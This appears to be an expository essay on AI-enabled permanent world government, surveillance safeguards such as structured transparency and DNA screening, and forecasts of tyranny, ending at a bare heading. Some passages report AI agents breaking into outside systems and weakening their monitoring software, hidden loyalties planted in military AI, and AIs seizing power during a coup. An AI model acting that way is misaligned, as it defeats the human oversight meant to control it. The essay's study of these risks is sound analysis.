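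Such an institution would need to know what its founders wanted. Writing preserves some of this, but a text cannot settle questions its writers never considered. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of cloning. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds. These could be uploads, if engineers learn to make them, or AIs that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. For each unclear case, the institution would start a fresh copy of a stored mind, explain the case and ask for a ruling.

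Digital error correction would keep the stored minds intact. In the simplest method, a computer keeps several copies of the data and uses the majority value wherever they differ, so the chance of an undetected error falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computers can protect calculations in the same way by running each step several times. The number of repetitions needed per step grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation of 10^18 steps is a million times as long as one of 10^12, but each step needs only about 1.5 times as many repetitions.

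Perfect storage does not guarantee stable values. An AI that acts in the world must keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. The institution could limit this drift by frequently resetting its AIs to a thoroughly tested state. Some jobs, such as research, require long experience, so less experienced copies would check the work and block anything dangerous. The institution could also give several fresh copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they reached the same conclusion. It could permanently stop AIs from considering any argument that repeatedly led them astray. An extremely cautious institution might halt work on philosophy and technology altogether, much as Caplan's world state could follow the rule "Avoid all change".

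Against random drift, Finnveden and colleagues suggest a majority vote among many AIs with slightly different backgrounds. Suppose that 11 copies vote and that each independently goes wrong with a probability of 10%. The majority goes wrong only if at least six copies do, and the probability of this is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. But if a common flaw makes all the copies fail together, the probability is still 10%. The difference is enormous over long periods. The table assumes that the institution holds one vote a year and that a single wrong decision would end it.

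| Who votes | Chance of a wrong decision | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 7 years |
| 11 independent copies | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 23 independent copies | 0.00005% | 1.5 million years |
| 11 or more copies that all fail together in 1% of votes | 1% | 70 years |

Extra copies are an easy defense against independent errors but not against shared ones. Copies of one AI have the same design and training, so they are likely to share many flaws. Finnveden and colleagues treat independence as a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances. To address flaws in the AIs themselves, they rely mainly on testing, supervision and tools that would let the institution read an AI's thoughts. A real institution could also survive many wrong decisions if it noticed them in time.

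Keeping copies in many places would protect the system from physical destruction, because if an earthquake destroyed one site, the others could rebuild it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. At that rate, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be 63%. Machines could face a lower risk, because asteroids and supervolcanoes cause worldwide damage mainly by filling the air with dust, which kills plants but does not stop a nuclear reactor.

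The institution would use surveillance to prevent deliberate attacks. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping into space, where they could build a rival power out of its reach. At the extreme, it could assign every person an AI watcher as capable as a human. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8.3 billion people around the clock would cost about $730 trillion a year, or six times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall to 1% of today's world economy after roughly 11 to 36 years.

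Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. AIs would do all the essential work, so a strike could not bring it down, and an attacker would have to destroy its copies everywhere. They are less sure about cyberattacks, since a single hack might spread more easily through a world with one central authority than through a divided one.

They are especially confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because one that accepts stagnation can avoid most of the things that change values. Over longer periods, they think an encounter with aliens is the most likely threat.

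A global tyranny could become permanent without anyone deciding on permanence at the start. Hardly anyone may want to create an institution that its own founders could never change, but rulers who feared the turmoil of rapid technological change might first seek security for a few decades, then extend it to centuries once they knew how. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers a totalitarian lock-in not particularly likely, because the regime would have to solve serious technical problems and overcome resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

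### Rulers who need nobody's consent

In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population, whereas an army of obedient machines would have continued. Svolik recounts that within days Ceaușescu was given a summary military trial and executed by firing squad.

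*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments serve their people largely because they depend on them to work, pay taxes, run the administration and fight. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. If it mistreats the groups from which it recruits, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individuals may refuse orders they find appalling. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies also gave states practical reasons to expand schooling and political rights. AI that replaced workers, officials and soldiers could remove all of these reasons at once.

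Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, because their governments need less from taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that governments living on taxes on AI would likewise have little incentive to look after their citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and says most people in such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries instead show that a government with its own income can keep its citizens fairly comfortable without giving them much say. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, and an automated state might not.

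A coup is one way to reach such a state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. An ordinary coup needs many conspirators, and most of the army must join in or at least not resist. If machines do the fighting, whoever controls their instructions controls the army. A developer could also build a secret loyalty to one person into the machines, and it might spread through the armed forces before anyone found it. Automation would therefore protect a ruler from rebellious generals but make the ruler newly vulnerable to the people who build and maintain the machines.

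Citizens could also lose control of their government without a coup. An army that keeps slow and expensive human soldiers may lose to an automated one, so each government has a reason to automate even if none wants to escape its citizens' control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to follow this reasoning. It notes that human control helped to prevent nuclear war, and asks whether automated weapons could leave any room for human disobedience. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, interpret them and advise on which ones to pass. Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes would then have less and less influence on what the state did.

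*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about politics, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a fair reply to the claim that automation must end democracy. Many elected governments could probably ignore an election result today if the army agreed, yet they do not try. Laws and habits, as well as fear, restrain rulers. But the possibility of strikes, mutinies and revolts has always backed up these restraints, and nobody knows how well they would hold without it. A government that no longer depended on its citizens would not necessarily be tyrannical, but if it were, it would be much harder to remove.

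### Why a world regime might decay

Kant predicted that a universal monarchy would collapse into anarchy because he assumed that laws weaken with distance, but machines could prevent that weakening. His argument about competition does not depend on distance. He thought that differences of language and religion would keep peoples apart, and that a lasting peace would come from a balance between vigorously competing powers. In *Perpetual Peace*, he contrasted this with the peace of despotism, which weakens every power and rests on "the graveyard of freedom".

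Robin Hanson also thinks competition is essential. Large organizations and complicated software tend to decay as they age, because each adjustment to present conditions makes the next one harder, and most never recover. The wider economy stays healthy because younger rivals replace them, but a world government would have no rivals to replace it.

Caplan partly replies that a regime without competitors can survive being inefficient. Even so, it would have to keep doing a few things well, such as detecting rebellions, maintaining its AIs and coping with disasters. Totalitarian regimes have been bad at noticing danger, because pointing out a problem can look disloyal. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AIs that reported bad news even when it looked disloyal would help a ruler who was willing to listen. Resetting them to a tested state would also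 counter the rot Hanson describes, by preventing old adjustments from accumulating. But the world would keep changing, and AIs in their original state might become less and less suited to it. Hanson generalizes from systems that people have built so far, none of which was designed to be reset repeatedly for a million years.

Rulers may also turn on one another. Insiders account for more than two-thirds of rulers' falls in Svolik's data, and insiders in a world government would still be ambitious. Their quarrels might even be worse. Caplan mentions George Orwell's idea that foreign enemies help totalitarian regimes keep up their fervor, and a world state would have none. If a quarrel split the state, one of the parts might liberalize, and people in the others could again compare their own government with a freer neighbor's.

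AI could reduce this danger by enforcing bargains between dictators and their allies, who now have no one to do so. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AIs to carry out a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. The rivals would first have to trust the AIs, and the programming contest in which software passed fake warheads as real shows how hard that could be. If a single person controlled all the AIs instead, there would be no bargain to enforce, but the regime would depend on that person's health, judgment and choice of successor.

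### If the machines do not obey

All of these schemes for permanence assume AI that reliably does what its owners want, which no developer can yet build. In 2026, leading developers disclosed cases in which their own agents broke into outside computer systems or weakened the software monitoring them, and methods for checking what an AI is trying to do remain imperfect. A ruler who relied on AI like this for every police station and missile base would be taking an enormous risk.

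Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved this problem, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of it. The AIs would not have to be smarter than humans. A dominant institution could also ban more capable but less reliable AIs, so it would have no competition to keep up with and could use slow and expensive methods to examine each system. The founders might also accept AIs that shared their values only approximately, since human heirs would not share them exactly either.

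This is persuasive for an institution that already controls the world. A group still trying to gain control is in a much worse position. It may be racing against rivals, with little time to test its AIs, and it will be tempted to use the most capable one it has. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that such a group has to trust its AIs in order to seize power, and cannot easily use other people to keep them in check. An attempted coup could therefore make it very easy for the AIs to take power for themselves.

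Unreliable AI could bring down a tyranny without returning power to ordinary people. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers fail to make advanced AI obey, the likely result is rule by the AI itself rather than a return to human politics. An AI that nobody could overrule would also be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and it might be just as permanent. Other outcomes are possible. AIs with different goals might fight one another, or they might fail in ways that disabled the regime and left people free to replace it. But for the second outcome, the failures would have to bring down a government without seriously harming everyone else.

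### Locking in democracy

The same methods could preserve a good government. Finnveden and colleagues list democratic decision-making, basic human rights and a ban on certain weapons among the goals that AIs could protect for millions of years. The institution could be made to change only through processes its founders approved, such as voting or moral reflection. Citizens could not overthrow it by force, but they could still vote to change its policies and leaders. Some stability of this kind may even be necessary, because if anything can change, a tyrant can still take power and make that power permanent.

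Such an arrangement would need a rule for what voters may change. A single vote could end democracy forever if voters were allowed to abolish elections. If the rule forbade this, the stored minds in this design would have to decide which reforms counted as abolishing elections. Hobbes argued that whoever judges a sovereign's limits is the real sovereign. By this argument, the stored minds would rule the democracy they were meant to protect, unless voters could replace them too.

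## Proposed safeguards and less centralized alternatives

Judges and voters would struggle to restrain a world government that already held a complete record of everyone's life. Some researchers would rather prevent such a record from being created, and want surveillance that reveals only plans for mass murder.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog does this well because its handler learns only whether a bag contains explosives. Cameras are poor by this standard, since the video that places a suspect at a crime scene also shows everyone else who walked past, and anyone who receives it can copy it. An overseer checking for abuse has to see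 the video too, and then someone has to watch the overseer, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

### Following one alarm

Cryptography can get around much of this. Suppose that a law forbids anyone without a license to make the DNA of certain lethal viruses, and that a small laboratory owns a machine that makes DNA to order. One order might pass through the system as follows:

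1. *Sensing.* The machine encrypts the order before sending it and adds a digital signature, which proves that the order came from a registered machine and that nobody has altered it.
2. *Screening.* Computers elsewhere compare the encrypted order with a list of forbidden sequences. One method, homomorphic encryption, lets them calculate with data they cannot read. Another gives each of several computers a meaningless fragment of the order and has them work out the answer together. The only result is whether the order matches the list.
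3. *Release.* After a match, the police still do not know who placed the order. A court, a parliamentary committee, a health agency, a privacy regulator and a foreign government each hold one share of the key to the customer's name, and any three of them can unlock it.
4. *Audit.* A public log records every search and every unlocking, without names. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so anybody who altered an old entry would have to alter all the later ones, and people with earlier copies would notice. The operators also publish a mathematical proof that they ran the approved program.

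Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components, and this example has all of them. Encryption provides input privacy, and the signature provides input verification. The yes-or-no answer provides output privacy, and the log and the proof provide output verification. The divided key provides "flow governance", or control over who can change or open the system.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key in 1979. To share a secret number s so that any three holders can recover it, a computer picks two random numbers, a and b, and draws the curve

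f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Each holder receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the whole curve, including s, which is its value at x = 0. Two points fit some curve for every possible s, so two holders who conspire learn nothing. (Real systems do this with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

Requiring more shares makes abuse less likely but missed attacks more likely. Suppose each of the five bodies has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to act on a real alarm, and they fail independently.

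| Shares required | Chance that corrupt bodies could unlock any name they liked | Chance that a real alarm goes unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If a single successful attempt would be fatal, the system could miss only one attempt in 8 million, by the earlier calculation. With three shares required, each body could wrongly refuse only about one real alarm in 430, even if nothing else in the system failed. That standard is demanding but not absurd for a narrow offense with clear evidence, and would be much harder to meet if the alarm were a vague suspicion about someone's behavior.

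Engineers have built all the parts separately. Using the master key to the internet's address system requires at least three of seven trusted volunteers, and web browsers check public logs of the certificates that identify websites. SecureDNA, a nonprofit, screens DNA orders in encrypted form. But nobody has combined these parts to watch a whole population, and cost is one obstacle. Homomorphic encryption can easily make a calculation a thousand times slower. If the earlier estimate of $530 per person per year for AI analysis of video rose by the same factor, watching everyone would cost more than 30 times the world's annual economic output. DNA orders are much cheaper to screen because they are short strings of letters.

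### What cryptography leaves open

The computers in this example search for whatever is on the list, and cryptography cannot determine what belongs on it. Part of the list has to stay secret because it would help attackers, so the public might not notice if someone added a sequence or, in another system, a banned book.

Apple faced this problem in 2021, when it announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in photos people uploaded to its servers. Apple could not have seen any match until an account had about 30. Critics replied that governments could order Apple to search for other images. Apple had promised to use only images listed by child-safety organizations in at least two jurisdictions, but it dropped the plan in 2022 and later said that such scanning could enable bulk surveillance.

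Someone must also be able to update the software. A proof that the operators ran the approved program offers little protection if a ruler can approve a different one. The key-holders could vote on updates too, but they might have to approve an urgent security repair within hours, without time to study it. A ruler could also bypass the encrypted system by installing ordinary cameras.

If a new ruler appoints the heads of all five bodies, the divided key protects nobody. Deleting every order that does not match would stop the new ruler from searching past orders, but nobody can easily prove that no copy survives. Trask and colleagues concede that the copying problem "can never truly be solved". They also stress that designers can use these tools for any purpose, and that people should ask whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal for.

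Michael Nielsen's proposal for "provably beneficial surveillance" faces the same question. He wants mathematical proofs where they are possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He finds it encouraging that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet seems to have done people relatively little harm. This is weak evidence that a singleton would be similarly harmless, because Apple has competitors and has to obey courts. He also gives a better reason for hope, which is that most existing systems have had little outside oversight, and this could obviously be improved. But when Nielsen (2026) asked in *Which Future?* whether surveillance could protect humane values by design, without a trusted authority, he answered, "Not with current understanding."

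### Inspecting secrets without learning them

Nielsen's examples of promising work include encrypted DNA screening and a method for inspecting nuclear warheads. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed the warhead method in 2014. It would let an inspector confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Neutrons pass through the warhead into a grid of detectors, which the owner has loaded with counts in advance. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to a detector, the owner loads that detector with 700. Every detector then ends at 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture, while a fake warhead produces a different picture.

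The owner could cheat by loading the detectors with counts that suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect warhead and which on a warhead already known to be real. A cheating owner has at most a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than one chance in 1,000 over ten rounds. A team at Princeton demonstrated the method in 2016, using metal cubes instead of warheads.

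A treaty on AI would need something similar for data centers, so that inspectors could confirm, without seeing the permitted models, that nobody was training a forbidden one. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors how the training led to each fingerprint, and the inspectors would verify this by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training.

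A zero-knowledge proof would give the strongest privacy. It shows that a calculation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for training, but proving each training step took about 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters. Leading models have many thousands of times as many parameters and train for a very large number of steps.

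Chips that certify which software they are running are faster but easier to attack. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that anyone with physical access could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A government has physical access to its own data centers, so these chips cannot yet verify compliance with a treaty between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

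### Limits on an authority with no equal

The founders of a world authority could also limit it by law. They could confine its mandate to weapons of mass destruction, so that police could not use its alarms to prosecute tax evaders or dissidents. They could assign the powers to search, arrest and judge to separate bodies, and have each power expire unless legislators renewed it. They could also preserve countries with different laws and ways of life, as Bostrom suggested, so that people could compare them and move between them.

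National governments have tried all of these, with mixed results. The section of American law that the NSA cited for its phone records program was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it, in a narrower form after 2015. Critics could object each time it came up for renewal, but it didn't lapse until March 2020, more than 14 years after the original date.

The law professor Ilya Somin doubts that a world constitution would hold. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, particularly in crises. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The risk over a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, which supports his argument more strongly than the 37% he gives. The 37% is the chance that the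 government stays democratic.

No outsider could enforce the limits, because a singleton has no equal. Its parts would have to restrain one another. Courts, legislatures and executives in many democracies already do this, which Hobbes thought impossible, and none of them has the last word on everything. Democracies can also usually count on soldiers and officials to balk at a flagrantly illegal order. A world authority with obedient machines would instead have to divide control of the machines. If each region owned its own police robots and data centers, it could resist a tyrant at the center but also a lawful order to shut down a dangerous laboratory, so the authority would no longer be a singleton.

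In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes an expiry date that is harder to ignore. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so no army could arrange an exemption. Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous. A surveillance system could likewise shut down unless several bodies renewed it. Tyrants would then need the active cooperation of all those bodies, whereas an ordinary expiry date requires only that legislators keep voting for renewal. However, a ruler who controlled the factories could make chips without the lock. Nobody has built the scheme, and Buterin calls it a stopgap because he expects that in about five years a laptop could do the work of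 today's supercomputer.

### Watching the bottleneck

If attackers need something scarce, governments can monitor access to it without monitoring most people. Bostrom himself suggests several controls of this kind for biology, including background checks on some laboratory workers and licenses for hobbyists. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. He thinks these controls would provide partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

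Many DNA companies already screen orders voluntarily, but a test in 2023 found large gaps. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The interception rate was about 5%, only slightly higher than that of the American airport screeners.

Better screening software should help, though attackers can use new software too. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs often failed to recognize their DNA. After the researchers and their partners improved the programs, they detected an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. Missing 3% is too many when an engineered pandemic needs only one success, though it would be acceptable for many crimes. An attacker would still need the skill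 to turn DNA into a weapon, so screening is one useful barrier among several. Desktop DNA synthesizers will weaken it unless their makers build screening into them.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin prefers to make attacks less harmful. His "d/acc" stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Like Bostrom, he would speed up protective technologies, but only those that do not give more power to a central authority. He objects to the Panopticon partly because the center can itself be dangerous. The World Health Organization, for example, took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

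Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases 4-fold, rapid testing 3-fold and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). That would be enough to stop measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

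This works only if the defenses are nearly everywhere. Suppose that half of all transmission happens in places without them. A person with measles who would have infected 15 others still infects

15 × (0.5 + 0.5/18) ≈ 7.9

and the disease keeps spreading. Buterin admits that adoption on a short timescale may be unrealistic today, but he argues that a world with superintelligent AI could install filters and sensors very quickly. He adds that even a partial defense could deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had much to lose. That may be true of a calculating AI or a government, but it does not help against the apocalyptic residual.

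Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in computer security, because developers can use AI to find their own mistakes before releasing a program. He also wants people to have personal AIs that warn them of manipulation. All this assumes that nobody is far ahead of everyone else, so he wants advanced technology to spread. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports that in a later essay he supports letting newcomers connect their products to those of dominant companies without permission.

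Spreading technology also helps attackers. *Which Future?* cites work by a group led by Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. Wide access to AI could therefore let more people cause a catastrophe before the filters and sensors are in place.

Nielsen compares the defensive approach to fire safety, which depends more on fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes than on safer matches. As of 2014, the United States spent over $300 billion a year on fire safety, or more than $900 per person, while Bostrom's Panopticon would supposedly cost $140. People pay for fire safety because fires are common and the benefits are obvious. They may be less willing to pay for protection against an attack that has never happened, so governments would probably have to fund much of it.

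### Mutual restraint without a world state

Filters and vaccines offer little protection against a nuclear first strike. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy, which correspond roughly to Hobbes's state of nature and his sovereign. Republics provide this protection by having their parts restrain one another, an arrangement Deudney calls "negarchy".

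Deudney's main example of negarchy between states is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The states gave up the right to fight one another but kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made the world too dangerous for anarchy, because no state can protect its people alone. He wants states to bind one another through far-reaching arms control rather than hand the weapons to a world government, since whoever controlled them could become a despot.

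This proposal comes closest of all to solving Hobbes's problem without a sovereign. But the American union it takes as an example broke down over slavery, in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, and a similar breakdown with nuclear weapons could end civilization. Somin is more optimistic about agreements on less contentious subjects. He points out that a handful of powers produce most greenhouse gases, and each knows an agreement is likely to collapse if it cheats.

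The proposals address different vulnerabilities on Bostrom's list. The list includes technology that lets a few people cause mass destruction (Type-1), strong incentives for powerful states to use destructive technology (Type-2a), slight harms by very many people that add up to devastation (Type-2b) and accidental devastation (Type-0).

| Proposal | Where it could help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
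| Structured transparency | Type-1, if preparations leave a recognizable trace | Type-2a, and attacks that nobody has thought to list |
| Verification of AI hardware | Type-2a races, and Type-1 while dangerous AI needs large data centers | AI that runs on a few chips |
| DNA screening | Biological Type-1 | Other technologies, and DNA from unscreened machines |
| Defensive acceleration | Type-1 and accidents, where a defense exists | Most of Type-2b, and attacks that no defense can stop |
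| Deudney's mutual restraint | Type-2a, and Type-2b if it extends to the environment | Type-1, unless every state polices its own people |

Several of these measures together would cover much more than any one alone, and none requires everyone to wear a camera. The hardest case is what Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a dominant recipe for ruin, a cheap and easy method of destruction that is extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people invent. His extreme example is a simple way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously. Filters would be useless against such a recipe, and if the ingredients were common, there would be no bottleneck to monitor. Nielsen thinks the only protection might be to suppress the branches of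 science that lead to it. Governments would have to identify those branches and enforce the ban everywhere.

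## Surveys, forecasts and the weighing of the two dangers

A government that suppressed whole branches of science everywhere would need either wide public support or the means to rule without it. Surveys suggest that many people would accept a world government, though perhaps not one that suppressed science in this way.

### What people want

For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. Each person read one description of a world government and rated it on a six-point scale with no neutral option. One description gave no details. Others promised free and fair elections or other ways for citizens to take part, or limited the government to global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, leaving everything else to national governments. Because the descriptions were assigned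 at random, differences in support should reflect the wording and not who read it.

| Description of the world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Support for the democratic, limited version was about 71% in China and between 75% and 82% in seven countries, including India, Egypt and South Korea. The United States was the only country where a majority opposed it, by 55% to 45%, and 70% of Americans opposed the version with no details. This is a serious obstacle, since no world government could do much without the United States. People in richer, freer and more powerful countries were generally less supportive, perhaps because they had more to lose.

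Support was also fairly mild. Of the 69% who favored the democratic, limited version, 28 points came from people who only "somewhat" supported it. None of the descriptions mentioned surveillance or whether a country could leave. Many respondents may have imagined a stronger United Nations, which would not be a singleton.

People seem willing to accept cameras. The World Values Survey's *Government has the right* (2023) reports that 82% of respondents in China in 2018 thought the government definitely or probably should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas. In the United States in 2017, 66% thought so, according to the survey's *Government has the right* (2024), but only 22% said "definitely", compared with 43% in China. These percentages come from raw counts, and some Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticize their government to an interviewer.

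More recently, Jungherr (2026), in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six police uses of AI, including live facial recognition and crime prediction. Attitudes were fairly permissive, particularly among people who expected AI to benefit society. But in experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, found that awareness of possible government misuse reduced support for digital governance tools. None of these surveys asked about putting a camera around everyone's neck, which would go much further than putting cameras on streets.

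### What AI researchers worry about

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. About half of them rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the same share said this of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Researchers were therefore about as worried about the attacks that surveillance might prevent as about the oppression it might enable.

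Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the question did not separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be. Another round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

An open question drew different answers. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use by criminals or members of the public came first, with 10.6% of answers. Concentration of power accounted for 3.9% and existential risk for 3.4%, while authoritarian rule had no category of its own. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize Grace's survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are.

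The two results are compatible, because a researcher can find a listed danger very concerning and still name something else when allowed only one answer. Neither survey included a question about how likely a permanent tyranny is.

### Forecasts of permanent tyranny

Few people have tried to estimate that. Caplan's 5% is his probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours also quotes the estimates he gave under particular conditions:

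| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents choose freely | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Political unification makes by far the largest difference, raising the risk 250-fold. The figures also imply that Caplan gives unification at most a 20% chance within a thousand years, because a 20% chance of unification multiplied by a 25% risk under it already gives the whole 5%.

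80,000 Hours made its own estimate for roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. It gave a 25% chance that AI or other technology makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself, a 25% chance that someone then tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%

The last figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. The first now seems too low, given how quickly AI has advanced, but raising it to 75% would bring the total to only about 0.9%. Doubling all three original figures would give 2.5%. Caplan's estimate of 5% in a thousand years is closer to these totals than it looks, since it equals about 0.5% a century if the risk is constant.

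The closest thing to a recent estimate of lock-in is a forecast of ordinary authoritarianism, under which regimes could still fall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, conducted in May and June 2026, about the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of these, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by 2040.

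The same experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI.

None of these long-range forecasts has a track record. Caplan's prediction could take two thousand years to confirm. No world government has ever existed, so there is no past rate to calculate, and a good record at predicting next year's elections may be little evidence of skill at predicting events that have never happened. To rule out a risk of 5% a century with 95% confidence, someone would have to observe 59 independent centuries without a tyranny.

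Forecasts can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points to an earlier survey by the same institute, in which rewording a question about existential risk changed people's estimates by a factor of 750,000. The forecasts are still useful for identifying which assumptions matter, but the exact figures are unreliable.

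### Comparing the two dangers

A simple comparison needs four quantities. Let d be the chance of devastation over the next century without a global surveillance system, and e the share of that danger the system would remove. Let t be the chance of permanent tyranny that the system would add, and k the number of times worse such a tyranny would be than devastation. Leaving aside its cost and everyday effects, the system is worth having if

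d × e > t × k

Suppose d is 10%, e is 50% and t is 1%. The two sides are then equal when k is 5, so the system is worth having only if permanent tyranny is less than five times as bad as devastation. Other assumptions give very different break-even points.

| Assumptions | d | e | t | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5 |
| The experts' 15% chance of catastrophe | 15% | 50% | 1% | 7.5 |
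| A less effective system | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| The system doubles 80,000 Hours' estimate | 10% | 50% | 0.31% | 16 |
| Caplan's estimate for a single world state, per century | 10% | 50% | 2.8% | 1.8 |
| Narrow controls, such as DNA screening | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 100 |

The values for narrow controls are guesses, but they illustrate why a modest measure can offer a better trade-off than a powerful one. With these values, narrow controls remove a fifth as much danger as the system in the starting example but add only a hundredth as much risk of tyranny.

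An e of 50% may be optimistic. The experts' 15% includes wars and natural pandemics, which watching individuals would not prevent. For attacks by individuals, e also falls as d rises. If d is 10% a century, potentially fatal attacks must happen about once every 950 years, and stopping half of them removes about half of the danger. But if there are 8,000 a year, a system that stops 99% of them still lets 80 through each year, and e is practically zero.

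A half-finished system might also add to t before it contributed much to e, since controlling protest takes far less accuracy than intercepting plotters.

### How much worse is something permanent?

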